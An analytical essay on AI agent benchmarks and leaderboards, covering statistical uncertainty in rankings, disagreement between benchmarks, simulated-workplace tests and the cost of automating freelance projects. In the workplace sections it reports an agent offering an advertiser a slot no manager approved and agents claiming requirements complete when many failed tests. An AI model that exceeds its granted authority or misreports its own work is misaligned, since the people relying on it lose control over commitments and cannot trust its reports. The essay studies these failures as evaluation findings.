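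Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers in 100 runs, and 22 other runs hit the budget limit before producing an answer. The model scores 60% if the researcher counts those 22 as wrong, and 77% (60/78) if the researcher excludes them. With a larger budget, the true result could be anywhere from 60% to 82%. A low limit also hurts models that reason at length more than it hurts others, so it can rank two models in the wrong order.

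A careful researcher would have looked at the empty replies, raised the limit and repeated the runs. Astra's error is worse for an employer than the cluttered graphic. Anyone can see that a graph is crowded, but a manager who read only the write-up could easily believe the finding. Someone has to check the set-up to discover the mistake, and then redo most of the analysis.

### Why 65% is not two thirds of the work

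Models with the same average score can differ in how many tasks they complete. A model that scored 100% on seven of the 11 tasks and 4% on the other four would average 65%, and Epoch could hand those seven tasks over to it. The average would be the same if the model scored 65% on every task and completed none of them. The October leaders were closer to the second case, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work.

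Meeting most of the items on a rubric is much easier than meeting all of them. If a task has k items and a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(meets every item) = p^k.

With p = 0.65, a model would fully satisfy a five-item rubric about 12% of the time and a ten-item rubric about 1% of the time. To complete half of its ten-item tasks, it would have to meet 93% of the items. The formula is probably too pessimistic because it treats the items as independent. An agent that misreads the request may miss five items at once, which concentrates its failures in fewer tasks. Even so, the share of tasks completed can be far below the share of items met. On AA-Briefcase, the knowledge-work test from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 met the highest share of rubric items, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports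 that it met every item on only 3% of tasks.

The items that models miss may also be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues give the example of research planning, where models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, whether in time or in difficulty.

On the other hand, removing the chart task made the models look worse. If Epoch had kept it and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average over 12 tasks would have been about 68%, and it would have completed one task instead of none. Mazeika and colleagues similarly left writing out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do much of it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always seem mostly too hard for AI, however much of Epoch's work it takes over. A running count of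 removed tasks would show progress better than the average score does.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the November test

Epoch also maintains the much broader Epoch Capabilities Index. The usual way to combine many benchmarks into one score, as this index does, is item response theory, a method from exam design. It gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results, on the assumption that

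expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d))).

For example, on a benchmark with d = 160 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 169 should score 71%, and one with 174 should score 80%. The method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests. But the scale, like Elo, has no natural zero, so no number on it corresponds to the level of a competent employee.

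In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, yet they were about level on Epoch's own tasks. One reason may be that the overall score doesn't show each model's strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also gives separate scores by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch's staff need data tools and analysis more often than difficult proofs, so Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering may have made up for its lower overall score.

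The three-point difference is also small compared with how much the scores change. Lee gives overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, so Astra's two published scores differ by as much as the two models did in October. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch switched the index on 4 November to a Bayesian model, a statistical method that gives each score a better-founded uncertainty range.

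Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. On 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch published the results of its second test, in which Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

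These results are compatible, because a model can rise on the index by getting better at whatever the benchmarks measure. Many benchmarks have definite answers, and developers sometimes train models specifically for such tests. A better score in mathematics would not have stopped Astra from misreading its own experiment. The index is useful for seeing which models are ahead and how fast they improve, but an employer can't use it to judge whether the best one is good enough.

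### An employer as the judge

Epoch's greatest advantage as an evaluator is that it bears the consequences of using the work. The graders of the Remote Labor Index have to imagine what a client would accept, whereas Epoch would be publishing Astra's false finding under its own name if it accepted the work. Epoch's decision to partly automate basic charts is also stronger evidence than any grade, because Epoch now relies on the result.

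But 11 tasks are too few to estimate how much of even Epoch's work AI can do. If a model fails all 11, the highest true success rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%.

Astra passed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If it had the same chance of success on each of Epoch's tasks, it would fail all 11 about 8% of the time, so the gap between its results on the two tests could be partly luck. A single attempt at each task adds to the uncertainty. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart, but one unlucky attempt could have hidden this ability.

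The employee standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments from colleagues when he writes, so an employee's first draft may need revision too. The models had to get everything right in one attempt, with only a new hire's knowledge of the organisation. Epoch could check this by giving new employees the same tasks, with one attempt and no help, and marking their work with the same rubrics. If they averaged 85%, a model that scored 65% would be only 20 points behind a new employee.

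Graders may also recognise AI output. In GDPval, experts grading unlabelled work could sometimes guess from the style which came from an AI, and Epoch's staff know their colleagues' work far better than those experts knew the professionals' work. Epoch's staff might mark a model down for sounding unlike Epoch, which is fair only if the house style matters for the task. They also have a personal interest in the result, because the test is about whether AI can replace them. Mixing in employees' work without names would reduce the problem, but probably not remove it in such a small organisation.

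Finally, Epoch is an unusual employer. Its staff study AI, and their graphics and experiments have little in common with a hospital's records or a builder's drawings. Even people who do similar work may get different results. Ho points out that some programmers use AI much more heavily than he does and may get more out of the same model. He would like people in many other fields to run tests like his. Their scores wouldn't be comparable with Epoch's, because each employer would have its own tasks and standards, but they could all report which jobs they had handed over to AI.

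## How far a ranking can separate models

In the November 2026 results for the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 5.5 is half a percentage point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That is one project out of 240, and another run or a stricter grader could have reversed the order. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 20 points ahead of both, which is much harder to explain by luck. Simple statistics can distinguish the two cases. A separate problem is that other benchmarks put the same models in a different order.

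### From percentages to counts

The published rates are multiples of 1/240, so the counts here are out of 240. If an agent passes a share p of n projects, its 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which works well even for small counts, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Agent | Round | Projects passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3.0% |
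| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 50 | 20.8% | 16.2% to 26.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 51 | 21.3% | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

These intervals treat the 240 projects as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If an agent tends to pass or fail all the projects of one kind together, the true intervals are wider.

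Scale AI's leaderboard gives no such intervals, so readers can easily make too much of the ranks. GPT-5.2 appears twice in the July table, tied for seventh at medium reasoning and tied for tenth at its default setting, although the two entries differ by only one project.

The index can separate models better now than at its launch. Elo scores and most other scales of ability depend on the logarithm of the odds of success, and the standard error of that logarithm is roughly

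1 / √(np(1 − p)).

This gives 0.41, or about 72 Elo points, for Manus's 6 passes and 0.13, or about 23 points, for Fable 5.2's 99 passes. A test is most precise for models that pass about half of it, and in 2025 every agent passed far less than that.

### Comparing models project by project

Separate intervals ignore the fact that the agents attempt the same projects. Some projects are easy for every agent and others are hard for all of them, which raises or lowers everyone's score together. A paired test removes this shared effect by looking only at the projects on which two agents got different results. The usual one for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's test. Here are invented counts for two agents:

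| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 44 | 16 |
| A fails | 4 | 176 |

A passes 60 projects and B passes 48. On 220 projects they got the same result, which reveals nothing about which is better. Of the other 20, A won 16. If the agents were equally good, each of these 20 would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

2 × P(at least 16 heads in 20 tosses) ≈ 1.2%.

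If the totals are still 60 and 48 but A and B passed only 20 projects in common, then A alone passed 40 and B alone passed 28, and the probability rises to about 18%. A leaderboard would show the same scores in both cases, even though the evidence that A is better is strong in the first case and weak in the second.

The leaderboards for the index show only totals, so outsiders can't run this test properly, but they can use the totals to set limits on its result. The evidence is strongest if the leader passed everything the other agent passed, and weakest if the two had no passes in common.

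| Comparison | Passes | Probability if all the lower agent's passes are shared | Probability if none are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 and 2 | 13% | 29% |
| Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 9 and 3 | 3% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 20 and 15 | 6% | 50% |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 38 and 20 | below 0.01% | 3% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 51 and 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 99 and 51 | below 0.01% | 0.01% |

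Researchers usually call a difference real only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Even the gap between first and last place in the October 2025 results did not meet that standard. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 meets it easily, regardless of which projects the two have in common.

With a lead of d projects, the probability is at least 2^(1 − d). For a lead of five, that minimum is 6.25%, which is too high, and a lead of six is enough only in the best case. The same rule applies to any test that runs each agent once and marks each task pass or fail. On Agents' Last Exam in late November, five tasks separated first place from fifth, so the results can't establish any of the order among the top five.

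Searching a whole leaderboard for differences requires an even stricter test. Scale AI's July table has 15 entries, which make 105 possible pairs. Even if all the agents were equally good, about five pairs could differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

Some other leaderboards do give intervals, and people often assume that two models with overlapping intervals are tied. This is too cautious. If the margins are m₁ and m₂ and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

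√(m₁² + m₂²),

which is smaller than m₁ + m₂. In Mercor's late October results for APEX-Agents, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% ±4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% ±4.7. The intervals overlap, but the difference is 6.9 ±6.4 points, so Argon's lead is probably real. On the GDPval re-run by Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 is 36 Elo points ahead of Fable 5.2 with a margin of ±37, which is just short of the usual standard.

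### Repeating the test

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed only once. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times on each of 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were on the task it never solved, so its results varied between runs on only one or two tasks. Any single run through the tasks would have given a score of 18, 19 or 20 out of 21.

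Harder work seems to vary more. When Mercor gave GPT-5.2 eight attempts at each task in APEX-Agents, the model passed 11% of the tasks every time, 60% of them never and 29% sometimes. Its average was 23%, so it must have succeeded in about 41% of its attempts at the last group. If its results on 240 projects followed the same pattern, the standard deviation of its total from one run to the next would be about

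√(240 × 0.29 × 0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 4 projects.

A model with 55 passes could easily get 51 or 59 the next time, on the same projects and with perfect grading.

Wilson's interval already allows for this kind of luck, so it doesn't need widening. The total variance for a score of 23% is 240 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 42, and variation between runs contributes about 17 of it. Even a very large number of repeated runs would therefore narrow the interval by only a little over a fifth, and making it much narrower would take more projects.

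Graders add some variation too. Suppose they wrongly pass 1% of unacceptable deliverables and wrongly fail 5% of acceptable ones. For an agent with 50 acceptable deliverables out of 240, random errors at these rates would typically change the total by about two projects, which is more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra. The note *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* points out that in GDPval, both experts and the automated grader agreed most on the less capable models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a person's. Grading may therefore be least reliable for the best models, whose order people care about most.

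Repeating a test doesn't remove differences in how evaluators set it up. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got an average of 55% ±3. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to settings. It adds that discrepancies are hard to trace because evaluators often don't publish details such as the exact prompt. If settings can shift a score by ten points on a multiple-choice exam, they could matter at least as much when an agent works for hours with dozens of programs.

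### The same models on six benchmarks

GDPx is the newest of the main alternatives to the Remote Labor Index. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched it on 1 November 2026. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist data companies and cover 11 fields, an average of about 19 tasks per field. At the launch, Opus 5.5 led with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%, according to Kan and colleagues.

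The gap between Astra and Fable, the top two models, is equivalent to about six tasks. If every task were pass or fail, and ignoring that both models did the same tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points. GDPx gives partial credit in some fields, so the real margin is somewhat different, but the order of the top two is clearly uncertain. Kan and colleagues describe Astra and Fable as "decisively above all other models". By the same rough calculation, Astra's 8.4-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon supports this description, but Fable's 5.5-point lead falls slightly short of the margin.

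A very difficult benchmark can be better at separating future models because scores have a long way to rise. For now, though, low scores make GDPx less precise. A test of this size gives less than half as much information about a model that passes 12% of tasks as about one that passes 50%.

The table shows the latest scores for five leading models, with the version in brackets where it varies. All dates are in 2026. Several evaluators show only their highest-ranked models, so a dash can mean that the model scored lower or was not tested.

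| Benchmark | Claude Fable | Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, 9 November | 41.3% (5.2) | 21.3% | 20.8% (GPT-6) | – | – |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, 26 November | 1,830 (5.2) | 1,866 | – | 1,733 | 1,856 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, late October | 68.6% (5.1) | 73.5% | – | – | – |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, late November | – | 43.4% | 42.6% (GPT-6) | 45.9% | 43.4% |
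| Epoch's own tasks, October | 65% (5.1) | – | 65% (GPT-6) | – | – |
| GDPx, 26 November | 16.4% (5.2) | 12% (1 November) | 19.3% (GPT-6.2) | 10.9% | below 10.9% |

Every model scored on more than one benchmark does well on some and less well on others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is within ten Elo points of first place on the GDPval re-run, but on GDPx it is behind Carbon, whose score is little more than half of Astra's. Astra leads GDPx, yet the top 15 entries on the GDPval re-run include no OpenAI model. Fable is behind Opus 5.5 on the GDPval re-run, although it has almost twice as many passes on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch's November test included both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hong's summary doesn't rank them.

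Any two of these leaderboards share too few of the five models for a rank correlation to mean much. With three models, two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six.

### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of tasks affects the ranking even when the evaluator stays the same. In September, Mercor published four rankings side by side. Sonnet 5.5 led APEX-Agents, and Opus 5.5 led the tests of accounting and software engineering. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led APEX-1, where the model answers a single request in text. No Muse model was in the top five in any of the other three rankings.

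New questions of the same type can also change the order. Mercor added its own questions to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Five models that had scored between 83% and 89% on the original scored between 47% and 73% on the extended version. GPT-6 Sol led Sonnet 5.5 by nearly three points on the original but trailed it by almost ten on the extended version. The original questions may have become too easy to show differences between good models, or their answers may be in the models' training data.

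Mowshowitz links Opus 5.5's remaining wins over Fable 5.2 to the grader, since they come on tests where a judge evaluates the deliverable and scoring is not fully objective. AI judges may well prefer Opus's style. But the Remote Labor Index, where Fable gained most, also relies on people's overall impressions. The difference in the kind of work seems a better explanation. Mowshowitz finds Opus 5.5 better for editing and uses Fable 5.2 for long or difficult jobs.

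The choice of scaffold can also reverse the order of two models. In the June results reported in the Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in Codex, 23.0% in Ale Claw and 21.1% in OpenClaw. Fable 5 passed 22.0% in Claude Code, which puts it behind GPT-5.5 in Codex and Ale Claw but ahead of GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw. If the ranking uses average score instead of pass rate, Ale Claw comes first at 45.8% and Codex second at 42.8%.

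The effect can be far larger. The Arc Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. Another model might gain even more from the powerful scaffold, or nothing.

The money and time a model is allowed have a similar effect, since a model that can reason for longer usually does better. On the GDPval re-run, Fable 5.2 drops from sixth place to tenth when it runs one setting below its maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the maximum setting averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the company's Intelligence Index, against a median of 13 minutes for comparable models. A ranking that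 gives every model the same budget could look quite different from one that lets each model use its best setting. The Remote Labor Index did neither in July, because Fable 5 had a higher cap than its rivals.

How much safeguards matter depends on the subject. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on the first version of its GDPval re-run, Opus 4.8 took over on only 2% of the tasks, or four or five out of 220. But on GDPx, safeguards can block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, three of the 11 fields. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking, which leaves out these fields and gives partial marks in law and finance. They see a case for either ranking. The first is more useful to a biologist who needs help today, because a refusal is no use to them, while the second comes closer to measuring what the models can do. Kan and colleagues suspect that another Google model,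 Gemini 4 Neon, leads in biology mainly because its rivals refuse more often.

Revisions to a test can also change a model's score. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported an Elo score of 1,861 for Opus 5 on the GDPval re-run in the summer. By November the score was 1,730, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed how it sampled comparisons and where it anchored the scale, and then released a new version of the test.

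Each place on a leaderboard belongs to a whole system run under particular conditions. Artificial Analysis makes this fairly clear with labels such as "Max, Default Fallback", which give the reasoning setting and show that another model may answer some requests. According to Anthropic, its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Those safeguards could put the two several places apart on a test with many cybersecurity tasks.

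### Large gaps and successive generations

The choice of scaffold or grader may matter only when models' scores are close. If one model is far ahead, a new scaffold or grader may change the size of its lead but would seldom reverse it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support for this. It lost 37 points with the standard scaffold, but its 63% was still the best score of any publicly released model, as Fortune notes.

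A large gap on one of the six benchmarks is good evidence that the order would hold if the evaluator repeated that benchmark, but much weaker evidence about the order on another. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index is one of the largest gaps in the table, but it disappears on the GDPval re-run. The order of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra can even reverse. Astra leads by about seven points on GDPx, a little more than the margin of error. On the GDPval re-run, if Artificial Analysis has rated Astra at all, Opus leads by at least 136 Elo points, which means that judges would favour it roughly two to one. Both gaps are too big to attribute to chance.

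The order of successive generations holds up much better. Seven models have scores on both the Remote Labor Index and the first version of the GDPval re-run. The Elo scores come from the December compilation *GDPval Leaderboard* (2025), the March 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, and scores Artificial Analysis published in June.

| Model | Projects passed on the Remote Labor Index | Elo score on GDPval-AA, first version |
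|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1,303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 1,474 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1,410 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 1,606 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1,769 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 1,890 |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 1,932 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Only GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.96. Of the 5,040 ways to order seven models, only seven agree at least this closely with a given order. The reversal is also weak evidence that the rankings disagree, because Opus 4.5's lead of three projects on the index is too small to be meaningful and GPT-5.2's lead of 64 Elo points is about the same size as its margin of error.

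The Elo scores put the seven models exactly in order of release, so a ranking by release date alone would also have a correlation of 0.96 with the Remote Labor Index. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that the two benchmarks measure the same quality in the models. Both show that models improved a great deal in ten months, though the three newest models also had a better set-up in the July round of the index, which helped to make that order clear.

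A stricter check is to compare each model with its direct predecessor on the same test. The September results from Mercor and the November results from Artificial Analysis contain nine such pairs from the Opus, Fable and Muse Spark lines. The newer version scores higher in eight. In the ninth, Muse Spark 1.3 is 1.6 points behind version 1.2 on APEX-1, within the margin of error. Google's Flash models may be another exception. Mercor had tested both Gemini 3.7 Flash and its successor, but only 3.7 Flash was in the top five on APEX-Agents.

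Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so comparing them gives an idea of how small an improvement these tests can detect. The newer model's lead is clear on the GDPval re-run (136 ±32 Elo points) and the accounting test (7.3 ±5.6 percentage points), only just detectable on APEX-Agents (7.7 ±7.1 points), and within the margin of error on the software test (3.9 ±8.7 points).

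## What a high score says about real work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It is tempting to conclude that AI can now do about 41% of remote work, or even that it could replace 41% of remote workers. Neither follows unless four other things are also true:

1. The index's projects are typical of remote work as a whole.
2. A job is just a series of separate projects.
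3. The person who receives the work can tell whether it is good without an expert's help.
4. The AI is still cheaper than a person after the client has paid for failed attempts and for checking.

In July, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made a narrower claim about the trend, saying that the index covers a wide range of work, so its rising score "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". A test can measure that speed without being representative, as long as AI improves about as fast at the work the test leaves out. That is also an assumption, and some evidence from simulated workplaces goes against it.

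### Projects and jobs

The index omits writing and any work that depends on conversation or teamwork, and other benchmarks fill only some of the gaps. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of all work activities, more than any other benchmark in the comparison, and all the benchmarks together cover 56.5%.

Clients' requests also change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI and Upwork study of job postings, found that AI-related postings combine tasks that clients less often requested together before generative AI. Most of the index's projects with known dates were up to five years old in 2025, so the index probably has few of these combinations.

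The economist Luis Garicano objects to counting tasks. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he argues that firms buy bundles of tasks, and that what matters is how cheaply a firm can separate one task from the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, in which AI can either help a person with one task or take it over and leave them the other. When the tasks are cheap to separate, which makes the bundle weak, AI takes over some of them and the job shrinks, whereas in a strong bundle AI makes the person better at the job without removing them from it. For example, an architect on a firm's staff may draw the plans, argue with the builder and remember what the client disliked last time. Someone who handed only the drawing to an AI agent would first have to write down what the architect had learned from the builder and the client.

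Every project in the index is work that a client has already separated from a job by writing a brief that an outsider could carry out. The score should therefore predict what happens to freelancers better than what happens to employees.

### A day at work

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests some of what a single project leaves out. In each of its 56 simulated companies, an agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that spans several departments and includes parts only colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to keep changing its priorities. Programs check the outcome, and the agent passes the day only if it meets all its responsibilities and does nothing the rules prohibit.

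Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

Fable 5.2 scores much higher here than on the Remote Labor Index, so a day in an organisation is not necessarily harder for AI than a freelance project. The two benchmarks test different skills, and Fable may find messages and company records easier than animation. But an employer needs an agent that succeeds day after day. If each day were an independent trial, an agent that passes 69.6% of days would get through a five-day week without a failure only 16% of the time (0.696⁵). People also fail on some days, and without human scores on the same 56 days it is hard to say how far behind them the agents are.

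Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, did put people in the agent's place. Their benchmark has 100 workdays in 60 occupations. The work is technically easy, and the difficulty comes from the people involved. Language models play the colleagues, with their own goals and authority, whereas in ORGWorld the colleagues follow lines written in advance. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move a local show to make room for a network broadcast. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told the right departments, but in two of three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

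Astra had the best results of the 11 models, passing 68.2% of single runs. Over three runs of each task, it passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 32% all three times (0.682³), so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An employer could delegate the half that Astra passed every time if they knew in advance which tasks those were.

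On average, the models passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 61.3% of those that required discretion and fairness. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% and failures to hold back by only 10%. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated strongly with how it did on most checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether it kept a confidence (0.30). This is the evidence against CAIS's assumption, since it suggests that models may improve more slowly at part of a job than they do in general ability. Eleven models are too few to be sure of a correlation as low as 0.30, though.

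Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The designers also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the scores probably understate how well agents would do on an ordinary day.

Agents can fail to finish a job for reasons other than difficulty working with colleagues. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested coding agents on 101 assignments in simulated engineering organisations, where 26 colleagues held different parts of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When two of the models received the full requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. A perfect brief, which the Remote Labor Index tries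 to provide, therefore makes a job easier but doesn't ensure that an agent finishes it.

Agents also do better when someone chooses the right files for them in advance. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of the criteria when an expert had selected the material for the task, and 68.0% when they had everything the employee could see.

### Knowing whether the work is good

Unlike the index's graders, a client has no professional's work to compare the AI's with, and often hires a freelancer because they can't do the work themselves.

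An agent's own report is not a reliable guide to whether its work is complete. Xuan found that 31% of the requirements agents reported as complete failed their tests. A client also cannot safely leave the checking to another model. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade workdays without the list of checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs.

Suppose a client gives an agent 100 projects, the agent returns 41 usable results and 59 unusable ones, and a checker accepts all the usable ones. If the checker also accepts half of the unusable ones, about 42% of the accepted work is unusable. If the checker accepts only a tenth of them, that share falls to about 13%.

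### What an accepted project costs

Take a $200 job, the median price in the index. The client lets an agent try once, pays someone to review the result and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. If C is the cost of the agent's run, R the cost of the review, H the freelancer's price and p the agent's success rate, the expected cost is

C + R + (1 − p)H.

This is less than H only if C + R is less than pH. With a success rate of 41.3%, the run and the review together must cost less than $82.60. The table assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that a review costs $20, the price of 20 minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour.

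| Agent's run | Review | Freelancer after a failure (average) | Total | Compared with $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $20 | $117 | $287 | 44% more |
| $40 | $20 | $117 | $177 | 11% less |
| $12 | $20 | $117 | $149 | 25% less |
| $0 | $20 | $117 | $137 | 31% less |

The first row uses the $150 cap that CAIS set for Fable 5 in July. A typical run may cost much less, so the second row could be more realistic.

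A client who never hires a freelancer and reruns the agent until it succeeds pays $170/0.413, or about $412, for each accepted project at the cap. In practice it would cost more, because an agent that has failed a project once is more likely than average to fail it again. Even at the cap, trying the agent first also saves money when a freelancer would charge more than $412. If the index's prices follow the log-normal curve its designers describe, about a third of the projects cost more than that, although a large project would also take longer to review.

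Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If that applied to Fable 5.2's work on these projects, a $150 run would cost about $12 a year later, as in the third row. Even if the agent then became free to run, the client would save less than a third, because most of the remaining cost comes from the agent's failures.

Cheap attempts can also create work that nobody would have paid a person to do. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a method's expected value as its success rate times the value of the finished job, minus the method's cost. A client who values a job at $160 won't pay a freelancer $200 for it, so an agent that completes the job doesn't take a sale from the freelancer. At a 41.3% success rate, a $40 agent run with a $20 review is worth trying, because the average gain is about $6 (0.413 × $160 − $60).

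### Success with some help

These benchmarks test agents that work alone, but people who use AI at work don't need it to succeed unaided. Epoch's polling, described in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026), shows that they still mostly use it for part of a task. People can therefore use AI heavily even when its automation rate is low.

Yi and colleagues, who work at Upwork, measured how much a little human help improves AI agents' results on 322 simple jobs from the company's marketplace. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completed a job only if it met every critical and important criterion. When it failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong, criterion by criterion, and the agent could try again.

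| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The gain was 11 to 14 percentage points, but some of it may come from just having a second attempt. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with letting the agents retry without feedback. Mercor's repeated runs of GPT-5.2 on APEX-Agents roughly indicate how much a second attempt helps. The model passed 29% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and it succeeded on about 41% of its attempts at those tasks. A second try without feedback would therefore have added at most 0.29 × 0.59 × 0.41, or 7 points. If the same held for Upwork's jobs, feedback would still account for about half of the gain or more.

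Feedback also costs money, because a freelancer has to examine the failed work closely. But one round of feedback raised GPT-5's success rate by 71%, and an automation rate based on unaided work would not include that gain.

A finer scale than pass or fail would help show partial progress. In Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), researchers rate how far AI has automated each task in AI research from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. An agent that goes from level 1 to level 3 on every project could greatly change a freelancer's working day without passing any more projects in the index.

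### Two readings of the index

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses the index in public campaigns. On 29 July 2026, it launched the AI Wage Loss Dashboard, which estimates the wages lost per person in each US state from the number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI and the workers' average salary. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), the CAIS announcement, reports that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of the year. It cites the index's rising score as evidence of what AI can do, but doesn't list the index among the inputs to the calculation.

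CAIS states that the dashboard ignores new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. The last omission alone can overstate lost wages several times over. If 100,000 people lose jobs that pay $90,000 a year, they lose $9 billion in wages over a full year, but only $3 billion if they all find equally paid work after four months. The count of job cuts could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring.

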